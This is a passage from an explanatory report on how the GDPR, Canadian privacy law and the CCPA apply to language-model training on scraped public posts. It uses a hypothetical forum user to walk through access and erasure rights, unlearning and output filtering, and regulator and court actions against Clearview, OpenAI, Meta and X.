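Suppose Marta finds the forum on a company's list and writes to the company. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to know whether the company holds data about her and to receive a copy, normally within a month. How easily the company can find her post depends on how it has processed the text and what she can tell it.

| What Marta supplies | Corpus as scraped | Masked, with page addresses | Masked, without page addresses |
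|---|---|---|---|
| Her username | Her posts, and replies that mention her | Nothing | Nothing |
| The thread's web address | The thread | The thread | Nothing |
| A sentence she wrote | The post and any copies | The same, if the filter didn't alter the sentence | The same, if the filter didn't alter the sentence |

A search of the raw text for fellrunner_marta84 would find even posts she had forgotten. Once a filter has masked her username everywhere, she can identify only the posts she remembers. If the company numbers the participants in each thread, as StarCoder 2's developers did, nothing connects her posts in different threads. Masking therefore protects her from strangers but makes her own data harder to find and delete. Most published corpora still contain usernames, so for now this is mainly a problem for the more careful developers.

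Article 11 of the GDPR covers this situation. A controller that does not need to identify people for its own purposes does not have to keep or collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it is unable to identify someone, it must tell that person so, if possible. The rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access, correction and erasure, then do not apply unless the person provides enough information to be identified.

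Marta can provide a link to the thread or quote a sentence, so "we can't identify you" should not be the company's final answer. IAPP's *Article 11 GDPR* warns that organisations misread the article as a reason to reject requests. The right to object, in Article 21, is not among the rights that lapse when a company cannot identify someone, but the company can do little about an objection to a post it cannot find.

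A company also doesn't have to keep identifying details in case somebody asks about them. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* gives the example of a photo dataset, whose holder may blur the faces even though people then can't request their own pictures. A company that cannot identify the people in its training data doesn't have to keep that data to answer requests either. It could delete the whole corpus after training, and Marta could then ask only about the model.

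Masking identifiers makes it harder to find a person's data when they send a request, but it is usually the better choice, because a model can't memorise an email address that was removed before training, and few people will send a request. A developer can reduce the problem by comparing requests with the scraped text before masking it. Keeping the page URLs also helps, but anyone who has them can go to the original post, so they belong in a separate file with restricted access.

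### Objecting and erasing

Marta has good reasons relating to her own situation to object under Article 21, since the post reveals an illness and her neighbours would recognise her. A company would struggle to show the compelling grounds it needs to refuse, because her post is one among billions. Article 17 entitles her to erasure if her objection succeeds, if the company no longer needs the data, or if it has processed the data unlawfully.

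Marta's diagnosis gives her an easier route to deletion. Under the EDPB's draft, a developer that relies on *GC and Others* must delete health data after a plausible request, so she would not have to explain how the post affects her. Jonas would have to object instead, because his name and coaching day are ordinary personal data.

Some developers may offer more than this to pass the balancing test. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) suggests that they leave time between collecting a dataset and using it, let anyone opt out without giving a reason, and erase data even where Article 17 doesn't require it. They could also accept reports of memorised data that include instructions for reproducing the output, and then try to remove the data from the model.

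A post deleted from one corpus can return in the next, whether the developer starts from a newer Common Crawl snapshot or the same old one, unless the developer keeps a list of content to exclude. That list must identify the post or its author. To avoid keeping a readable list of people who asked for removal, the developer can store a keyed hash of each username or address, then hash the words on incoming pages with the same key and drop the matches.

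### What companies offer

Removal forms are common. OpenAI introduced one in 2023 for people who want ChatGPT to stop giving out details about them, and asked them to include the prompts that had produced those details. This suits someone who has already seen a harmful answer. Marta probably has no prompts to include, because a model trained on her post only once is unlikely to repeat it. The CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* says a simple written or oral request should be enough.

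The forum's administrator can block crawlers with robots.txt, but Marta cannot. The block affects only future crawls, unless a developer also applies it to older snapshots, as Apertus's makers did.

Tools for searching training data exist mainly for open corpora. The BigCode project built "Am I in The Stack", which let programmers enter their GitHub username, see which of their projects were in its dataset, and ask to have them removed from later versions. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace finds passages in a model's answers that match its training text word for word. The companies with the most capable models don't publish their corpora, so outsiders can't search them. Letting everyone search them would also create a privacy risk, since a neighbour could look for "midwife in Velm" as easily as Marta could.

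Outsiders can't easily check whether a company's removal process works. Someone who asks OpenAI to remove their data can't inspect the corpus or the model. If ChatGPT stops giving an answer, the company may have deleted the data, blocked the prompt or changed something unrelated. For an independent test, people with known entries in a corpus would need to request deletion, and the testers would need access to the corpus before and after. That is feasible for open corpora but would require a regulator's powers for closed ones.

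### Is the model itself personal data?

By the time Marta writes to the company, it has probably trained a model on her post. Whether she has any rights over the model depends on whether it contains personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about that.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI), argues that a trained language model does not contain personal data. The argument rests on how a model processes text. Software first splits "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is about a person, and turns each into a number. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reflect which tokens tend to follow which in a given context. On this view, a learned pattern such as "ller" often following "Mü" describes the German language rather than a particular woman called Mia Müller.

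The commissioner contrasts this with cases in which the Court of Justice found personal data, such as IP addresses, exam scripts and vehicle identification numbers. Each refers to a particular person or their property, while the parameters have no such targeted link. Researchers have extracted training text from models, but the commissioner doubts that this changes the result. Extraction takes expertise and money, checking it requires access to the training data, and bypassing a company's protections may be illegal in Germany. Extraction therefore might not count as a means someone is reasonably likely to use.

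A text file containing Marta's post is personal data, even though the file stores letters as numbers and no single letter is about anyone. The argument about tokens would wrongly exclude it. When models are compared to encrypted text, the HmbBfDI correctly replies that a key restores the whole text, while nothing restores a model's whole training corpus. But extraction tests like those on Pythia recover one detail at a time, and someone who gets Marta's email address out of a model doesn't need the rest of the corpus. Marta can also confirm a leak of her own address without the training data.

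The EDPB reached a different conclusion in December 2024, after the Irish regulator had asked for an opinion. It considers that a model's parameters can "absorb" information about people, and that information can relate to a person even in a form that only software can read. A model designed to supply personal data, for example one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

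1. Somebody extracts personal data about that person directly from the model.
2. Somebody obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the model, including from a leaked copy. They may expect more of a model that anyone can use than of one restricted to a company's employees. They will look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model withstood attacks. Resisting one kind of attack doesn't show that a model resists others. The developer has to document all this, and if its documents don't convince the regulator, it may have breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

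This test is very demanding, because a model fails if even one person's address can be extracted from it. Few large models trained on raw web text could pass, judging by the published extraction results. A model trained with differential privacy, like VaultGemma, has a better chance.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) likewise argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* that models memorise some of the personal data in their training corpora, so the GDPR can apply after training. The CNIL takes the EDPB's approach in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* and is helping to develop a software library that assesses whether a model processes personal data.

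| Question | HmbBfDI | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Does a language model contain personal data? | No | Often, depending on the model |
| What can people's rights cover? | Training data, prompts and answers | The model too, if it is not anonymous |
| Does unlawful training affect another company that uses the model? | No | It can, and the company should check how the developer got its data |

The EDPB's view carries more weight, since national regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of its opinions. The Court of Justice had not ruled on the question when either document appeared. The two positions are close in practice, because both allow Marta to complain about what a chatbot tells its users. They differ most over a model that nobody is querying, such as a file of parameters on a website. The HmbBfDI's view is that data protection law does not apply to storing that file.

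### False statements about real people

In some cases, there is nothing in the corpus to delete because the model invented the claim. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, it described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his children and tried to kill a third, according to the newspaper Dawn. The false story included real details of his life.

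The complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025 therefore relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d). In it, noyb asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it stops producing false results. The HmbBfDI's reasoning would support the first demand but not the second, because the HmbBfDI holds that the accuracy principle doesn't apply to the model itself.

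noyb had complained about OpenAI in 2024 over a wrong date of birth. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports OpenAI's answer, which was that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. ChatGPT also stopped telling the story about Holmen, but noyb attributes this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. A web search gives the model better material to answer from and leaves its parameters as they were, so the same model might still invent crimes when it runs without search.

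The Irish regulator had taken over as lead authority on Holmen's complaint by June 2025. noyb's case page still listed it as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after the filing.

### Blocking, unlearning or retraining

A company that accepts Marta's request can change what the model outputs, change the model, or train a new one. Germany's federal data protection commissioner asked for views on this in the summer of 2025, and more than half of the responses came from business. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarises the 30 responses that the office evaluated. To honour requests for access, correction or deletion, 76% favoured measures around the model, such as output filters, and only 4% considered machine unlearning usable. These are opinions, and companies have an interest in favouring the cheapest method.

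**Blocking outputs** is quick, and it requires a small check on each reply for as long as the product runs. It works best for a rare full name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of a law professor and an Australian mayor it had made up accusations against. The block also affected everyone else with the same names. A filter can't block a common first name like "Marta", and to block Marta's diagnosis the company would have to store a rule that links her to it.

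When a chatbot runs on the company's own servers, a filter that works keeps neighbours from learning about a person's illness. Privacy World objects that filters do not reduce the intrusion at all, because the data stays in the parameters and is only kept out of the output. This is too strict for such a chatbot, but it is right for a model that people can download and run without the filter.

**Machine unlearning** changes the model's parameters without repeating the whole training run. A common method briefly trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. This uses a tiny fraction of the original computation. The developer needs a copy of what it wants the model to forget, so if it had masked or deleted Marta's details, she would have to provide them again.

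Unlearning has had poor results so far. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearned models before and after rounding their parameters to four bits, a routine way to run a model on cheaper hardware. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% afterwards. Unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding mostly undid it.

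In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts and then retrained the model on some of them. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, which suggests that a model can stop giving an answer while still holding the information. The study did not test the removal of one person's details found on a single page, and a fact that the model has learned only weakly may be easier to remove.

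Unlearning is also limited by which data the developer targets. According to one response to the German consultation, a developer could remove every official picture of Mickey Mouse and the model would still contain information about him from copies and references. If Marta's neighbours have also written about her illness, removing her own post leaves theirs. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping treat unlearning as a possible alternative to filters or retraining only if the methods can one day guarantee deletion.

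**Retraining** on a corpus without the post is the only one of these remedies certain to remove its influence. Meta reported that training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 2024 took 6.4 million hours of AI chip time. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that is about $13 million, and the largest models cost far more. Regulators are unlikely to demand retraining over one post. The EDPB's opinion allows them to order a company to erase a dataset or even a model after unlawful processing, but they must consider whether the order is proportionate.

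The company can avoid almost all of this cost by deleting every post that people have asked it to remove before it trains its next planned model. Several responses in Germany recommended this. But Marta then has to wait for the new model, and the old one may stay in use for months or years. Retraining can also expose other people's details, as Borkar and colleagues found, so the company should test the new model for leaks about everyone, not just those who complained. If it has published the old model's parameters, it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

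## What have regulators and courts decided about training on people's posts?

No European court or regulator has yet made a final ruling on whether a company may train a language model on text scraped from other people's websites, but several have decided related questions. Regulators fined Clearview AI for scraping photographs of faces. A German court let Meta train on its own users' public posts, and a court in Rome annulled a fine on OpenAI without deciding whether its training was lawful. The most detailed findings on scraped text come from Canada.

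Much depends on whose site the posts came from. Meta and X train on posts from their own platforms, so they can notify users in the app and let them object before training starts. Clearview and OpenAI copied other organisations' sites and usually had no way to reach the people on them. If Marta had written about her diagnosis in a public Facebook group, Meta could have told her it planned to train on such posts.

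### Clearview AI

Clearview, a US company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media and turns each face into a numerical code, which it stores with a link to the page. When a customer, usually a police force, uploads a photograph of someone, the software returns faces with similar codes and the pages they came from. The codes are biometric data, one of the GDPR's special categories. Regulators rejected the argument that anyone may reuse a photograph because it is public, and found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data.

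| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.55 million |

Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that European law doesn't apply to it. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* puts its European fines at about €100 million. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that, according to noyb, Clearview has paid none of them. In October 2025 noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties, and CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition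 data scraping* notes that the managers could go to prison under Austrian law. Prosecution might work better than a fine, since managers travel and the company's money stays in the United States.

According to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) first proposed fining Clearview just over £17 million, then imposed less than half of that and ordered the company to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal quashed the fine on jurisdictional grounds in October 2023. It held that Clearview's work fell outside the scope of the law because its customers were mostly police and national security agencies.

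The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. In the tribunal's view, the exception for activities outside EU law doesn't cover private companies that process personal data, as Faegre Drinker's *Decision of the UK Information Commissioner's Office Tribunal on Clearview AI* (2025) explains. In December 2025 the tribunal gave Clearview permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). That left the fine unsettled three and a half years after the ICO imposed it.

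### OpenAI and the court in Rome

On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered a list of changes, and the service returned at the end of the month with fuller notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

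The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, the charge was that OpenAI had not proved that it had identified a legal basis for training ChatGPT before it began. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) summarises the main finding more broadly, as training without an adequate legal basis. Under the GDPR's accountability rule, a company can be at fault for not assessing its legal basis on time, even if the assessment would have come out in its favour. The fine also covered the unreported data breach, the privacy policy, the lack of age checks, and an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023 and OpenAI had not run properly.

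OpenAI raised ten objections to the Garante's decision. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision. The court accepted the first objection, that the Garante was the wrong authority, so it did not rule on the objection about training.

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with a main office in the EU deals with the regulator of the country where that office is, called the lead authority, about processing that affects several countries. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023. The Irish regulator recognised it on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it decided the case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then, and it had sent Ireland only the files on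 continuing violations.

The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. It added that, under the Garante's distinction, a judge would have to examine the violations in detail to determine which regulator had jurisdiction. Regulators in other countries had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

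PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that the ruling exposes a structural weakness, since a company can move an investigation to another country by opening an office there. The dates only partly support the charge of gaming, because OpenAI created its subsidiary six days before the Italian ban. Still, the Garante spent 19 months on the case, and that work now counts only if Ireland's regulator takes it up. The Garante could appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation, but only on points of law.

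PPC Land also calls this the only GDPR fine ever imposed on a generative AI launch, but the Garante fined Luka, the US maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, though that case was mainly about the chatbot's own users. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record on generative AI as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", which is accurate at least for scraped training data.

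### The Canadian findings on OpenAI

One federal and three provincial regulators in Canada investigated the data behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and published their findings on 6 May 2026. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), more than 99% of the text used for pre-training (the main stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token) came from crawling publicly accessible pages, and the rest came from licensed datasets.

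The regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose but found the collection too broad. The sources included social media and discussion forums, which contain information about health conditions, political views and children. OpenAI had filtered out dark web and pornographic sites, duplicates and content that broke its policies, but those filters would not have removed Marta's post.

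They also rejected OpenAI's claim that people had given implied consent by posting publicly. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia offices require express consent if information is likely to be sensitive or if people would not reasonably expect the use, and few people in those years expected anyone to train a chatbot on their posts. OpenAI also could not have relied on the exception for "publicly available" information, because it covers only some of the sources a crawler can reach.

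All four found breaches, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI has since put things right.

| Regulator | Outcome on consent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | Conditionally resolved | New safeguards greatly reduce the remaining risk |
| Québec | Unresolved | OpenAI had not documented how it informed people or obtained consent |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Unresolved | OpenAI has not obtained consent for scraped data and cannot obtain it |

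The last row contains the harshest official finding so far on a large language model's training data, since on that reading no safeguard can make a scraped corpus lawful. But the two provinces joined the others in recommending improvements and monitoring whether OpenAI keeps its promises, rather than ordering it to stop.

A filter for personal details was the safeguard that persuaded the federal office. OpenAI told the regulators that it now runs a tool over scraped and licensed pre-training data to detect and mask personal details, including names and phone numbers. It said this more plainly than in its announcement of the Privacy Filter. The overview doesn't identify the tool or give its miss rate. OpenAI said the tool ensures that models do not learn from such data, but that can be true only of the details it catches.

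The federal office also gave OpenAI credit for retiring GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, though newer models had replaced both by then. It reasoned that people now know more about AI training and so are more likely to expect it. That makes sense for a post written in 2026, but learning about AI training now is too late to affect what someone wrote about her illness on a forum in 2015.

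OpenAI disputed most of the findings but made further commitments. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT* lists deadlines of three and six months, along with quarterly progress reports. The six-month deadline passed in November 2026. One commitment is to explain more plainly which sources OpenAI trains on. The regulators had found that people reading its privacy pages might not realise that a blog or forum post could be used for training.

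### Meta and the Cologne court

Meta planned to start training its AI models in June 2024 on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, the Irish regulator raised concerns, and Meta paused. Formally, Meta agreed to a request, so there was no decision that either side could appeal, though Euronews (2025) describes the request as an order to halt.

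Ireland's regulator then asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models (described in the previous section) and reviewed Meta's revised plan against it. By May 2025 Meta had made its notices clearer, simplified the objection form, given people longer to use it and added measures to remove identifying details. The regulator let Meta go ahead on 27 May without formally approving the plan, and asked for a report in October on how well the safeguards were working.

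A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the higher regional court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. The court refused on 23 May 2025, holding that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. It found that training needs large amounts of data, that Meta could not reliably anonymise them all, and that no milder method would work as well. In the balancing test it gave weight to four facts:

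- Meta would use only posts that search engines could also find.
- It had announced its plans in 2024 and told users through its apps.
- Users could object, or switch their posts to non-public.
- The training data would not contain users' names, email addresses or postal addresses.

Removing names is easier for a platform than for a scraper, because Facebook stores the author's name separately from the post and can leave it out. It would still need a detector to remove Jonas's name from Marta's post.

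The court knew that posts would include sensitive facts about third parties. Following the reasoning of *GC and Others*, the search engine judgment, it held that the prohibition on processing special-category data would apply to a third party's data only after that person asked Meta to remove it. Jonas would have to discover that somebody had written about his illness, and ask for the data to be removed, before the prohibition protected him. The EDPB's draft guidelines, published a year later, also use *GC and Others* but require more in advance.

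The court also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, because Meta would not combine one user's data from different services into a profile. The ruling cannot be appealed further because it was made in German urgent proceedings. The court examined the case only briefly, as such proceedings require, and the ruling binds only Meta and the consumer organisation, so another court could reach a different result after a full trial.

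### X and Grok

X, formerly Twitter, began using EU users' public posts to train Grok, the model behind its chatbot, without the advance discussions that had delayed Meta. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) made an urgent application to the High Court in Dublin, the first lead authority to do so. X agreed to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). In September X made this commitment permanent and the court struck out the case, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024).

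X's undertaking in this settlement, as the regulator described it, covers only the data from those three months. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons (2025) read it too broadly when they say X promised never to train Grok on EU users' data and deleted what it had already processed. The undertaking's narrow scope would explain why the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into training Grok on public posts, including whether the training is lawful and whether X told people enough about it. The regulator had announced no decision by early December 2026. A second inquiry, opened in February 2026, concerns sexualised images that Grok made of real people, not its training data.

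### Which decisions carry over to scraped text

No court in the European cases examined a developer's scraping of other people's text. The table separates reasoning that would apply to such a developer from reasoning that depends on the facts of each case.

| Case | Applies to a developer training on scraped text | Depends on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview | Public material is still personal data, and copying it needs a legal basis | The balance of interests, since Clearview's product exists to identify strangers |
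| OpenAI in Italy | A developer whose main EU office is in Ireland answers chiefly to Ireland | Nothing, as the court did not examine the training |
| OpenAI in Canada | Scraping forums without strong filters takes in more than necessary | The consent requirement, as Canadian law has no general equivalent of legitimate interest |
| Meta in Cologne | Developing AI is a legitimate interest and can require a lot of data | The weight of in-app notices, prior objection and privacy settings |
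| X | Nothing binding, because the parties settled | The scope of the undertaking |

A developer could cite the Cologne ruling for the first two conditions of legitimate interest, the interest itself and necessity. For the third, the balancing test, it would need a substitute for Meta's notices and settings, such as a searchable list of sources and an opt-out that works before training. The Canadian findings show how the balancing test can turn out without such measures.

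Meta's win doesn't help anyone else who wants to train on Facebook posts, because the court relied on what Meta had told its users. An outside company that scraped the posts wouldn't have given those users any notice.

### What the Irish regulator does before a launch

Ireland influences AI training mostly outside the courts. Many of the largest technology companies have their EU headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead authority. Under a voluntary scheme it calls supervision, companies show the Commission their plans before launch and it proposes changes. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) compares this scheme to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under a regulator's oversight, and distinguishes it from formal inquiries.

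Between 2021 and 2025 the regulator dealt with about 180 AI products and services this way, an average of 36 a year (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The products ranged from language models to facial recognition and age checks, so not all of the 180 involved training on people's posts. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounted for 25% of all the regulator's engagement with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that share, or about a fifth of the total.

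Most engagements ended in recommendations. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of them involved transparency. She calls them decisions, but the DPC's report calls them recommendations, which a company can decline without breaking an order. The regulator criticised notices that were hard to find or that appeared in features people don't use. It also told companies that they must inform people before processing their data, and that explaining it afterwards is not enough. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they considered legitimate, such as stopping criminals from learning how a fraud detector works.

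The other main theme was legitimate interest as a basis for training. The regulator reports "significant improvements" in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children, but it is judging its own work, and outsiders can't compare the plans that companies submitted with the products they launched. The scheme's advantage is that changes made before training can keep data out of a model, since a fine years later can't remove it.

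Irish fines also take a long time to collect. By September 2026 the regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion and companies had paid barely €20 million, under half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before it is due, and companies appeal. Unlike Clearview, which refused to pay, these companies have offices and assets in Ireland and will have to pay if they lose their appeals.

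### Private messages and AI agents

The newest dispute concerns data that AI agents can gather but web crawlers cannot reach. An agent that carries out tasks for someone may need access to their email and messages, which include what other people wrote to them. In November 2026 X suspended its use of material about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered and that X had used in training. It did so after the Irish regulator asked it to stop, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO.

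On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) announced that several global technology companies, which it doesn't name, had committed not to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extract from private message services. The companies had planned to do so before talks with the regulator, which considers that training on private communications intrudes seriously on users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies also promised not to train on special-category data, such as health data from connected apps, and talks with others continue.

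The statement is unusually firm for a regulator that mostly issues recommendations. Suppose Marta emails a friend about her diagnosis, and the friend connects an agent to the inbox. Marta hasn't agreed to this and has no account with the company behind the agent, so she wouldn't see its notices or its opt-out. Jonas is in the same position when Marta mentions him on a public forum. The argument about people who don't know their data is involved therefore applies to scraped text too, although people expect much less privacy on an open page than in an email.

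The commitments are promises to a regulator, not a ruling. Because the companies aren't named, the public can't check who made them, and anyone who wants to complain about a breach would first have to find out that the promise existed. The regulator has said it will act if companies break their commitments.

### How much enforcement has changed developers' practice

Regulators have had the clearest effect on companies that consulted them before training or were stopped early. Meta started about 11 months late in the EU, with better notices and a simpler way to object. X gave up training on three months of EU posts. The companies with agents dropped a source of data before most people knew they had planned to use it. Italy's 2023 ban also worked within weeks, because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. The €15 million fine that followed had no comparable effect.

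Enforcement has done less to change the text in web-scraped corpora. OpenAI made the most important change, masking names in pre-training data, during the Canadian investigation, but it also had other reasons to do so, including extraction attacks and complaints about ChatGPT's answers. No regulator has made a company delete a language model because of scraped text, and none of these cases involved the makers of open corpora.

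Companies now explain more about their training, filter more data and offer more ways to object, but they still train on public posts. The large consumer companies have changed most, because they could lose users and have offices that regulators can contact. A developer that trains on Common Crawl and publishes a model without selling anything in Europe has had little reason to change. The Irish inquiry into Grok, which has been running for nearly 20 months, could produce the first binding GDPR decision on training with public posts.

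## What do the CCPA and other California laws require?

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all have their headquarters in California, but the state's privacy law, the CCPA, requires much less of them than the GDPR does when they train on public posts. The CCPA doesn't require companies to have a legal basis for collecting personal information. It gives Californians rights against companies that hold information about them, but those rights don't cover most of what people post publicly.

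### Who has to comply

The CCPA applies only to for-profit businesses that operate in California and meet at least one of three thresholds. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists the current revenue threshold as $26.625 million a year. The second threshold depends on how many people's information a business buys, sells or shares, and the third on how much of its revenue comes from selling or sharing that information.

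"Sharing" here means passing on personal information for advertising based on people's activity across websites. Copying web pages does not count as buying, selling or sharing, so a start-up with little revenue could scrape posts by every Californian and still fall outside the CCPA.

Non-profits generally fall outside the CCPA, because it covers only organisations run for the financial benefit of their owners. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) list government bodies and many non-profits as examples of "nonbusinesses". The CCPA therefore does not cover Common Crawl, the Allen Institute, public universities or most private universities. A non-profit is still covered if a covered business controls it, shares a brand with it and shares consumers' personal information with it.

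Having a non-profit do the scraping doesn't exempt a company from the CCPA. The statute defines collecting as obtaining, receiving or accessing information by any means, so a large company that downloads FineWeb is itself collecting whatever personal information is in it.

### The exemption for public information

The CCPA, as passed in 2018, exempted only government records, and only for uses compatible with the reason the government kept them. The legislature dropped the compatibility condition in 2019. In 2020 voters approved Proposition 24, which added two more clauses and extended the whole exemption to sensitive information, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026). The table gives each clause a short name and applies it to the example post, assuming Velm is in California.

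| Clause | What it exempts | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Government records | Information lawfully available from federal, state or local records | Nothing in the post, though it would cover a public register of midwives |
| Open publication | Information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, or that comes from widely distributed media | What she wrote about herself |
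| Passing on | Information made available by somebody the person told, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience | Probably what Jonas told her |

A separate exemption covers lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public concern, which would include a politician's conviction but hardly a midwife's illness.

The exemption for publicly available information doesn't cover a post that only approved friends can see. Information must also have become public lawfully, so a stolen customer list is still personal information after a thief posts it. Biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge never counts as publicly available, so a company that builds a database like Clearview's from Californians' public photographs can't use the exemption for its face codes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2026) sets out the current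 definition of biometric information as information used, or intended for use, to establish identity. The developer of an image generator could argue that photographs in its corpus don't meet that definition.

### Did Marta make her diagnosis public?

Under the CCPA, Marta almost certainly made her information public. The California Privacy Protection Agency lists pseudonymous profiles such as "user1234" as personal information and health information as sensitive, but it excludes from both categories anything that people make available without restriction. Marta posted her username, email address and diagnosis on an open forum, so all three are exempt. She may have meant the post only for local runners, but she did nothing to restrict who could read it.

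If the forum showed posts only to members, the answer would change because the open-publication clause would not apply. If another member copied the post to an open page, a developer could argue that the passing-on clause applies. That argument would depend on whether posting in a members' forum restricts a post to a specific audience. The more natural reading is that it does, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

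Jonas published nothing himself, so the open-publication clause applies only if a small running forum counts as "widely distributed media", a term the statute doesn't define. The passing-on clause fits better. If Jonas told Marta that he coaches on Tuesdays and set no conditions, she was free to make that public, and the information is exempt. If she only saw him at the track, he arguably never disclosed anything to her, and the case for exemption is weaker.

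Suppose Marta had added that Jonas was recovering from cancer. Whether the CCPA protected him would depend largely on whether he had asked her to keep it to herself, which a developer can't learn from the page. Under the GDPR, the developer would need an exception to Article 9 either way, because Jonas had not published the fact himself.

### What the exemption leaves covered

A web-scraped corpus still contains information that the exemption doesn't cover, such as leaked phone lists and some of the identity documents in the CommonPool audit. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset, and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. A business covered by the CCPA could not rely on that answer, because it is responsible for the copies it holds. Whether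 the exemption applied would depend on whether the patient, or widely distributed media, had lawfully made the records public.

Removing identifiers can also take data outside the law, but only if the data meets the strict conditions for "deidentified" information. It must not be reasonably possible to use the data to infer information about a particular consumer or to link it to one. The business must also publicly commit not to re-identify anyone and bind every recipient by contract to the same rules. Marta's masked post would fail the first condition, since a village of 900 probably has only one midwife. Anyone who offers a corpus for open download would need terms that bind every person who downloads it.

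### Rights to know, delete, correct and limit

A company that receives a request to know, delete or correct covered information must confirm receipt within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days, which it can extend to 90.

| Right | What a Californian can ask for | Main obstacle for scraped text |
|---|---|---|
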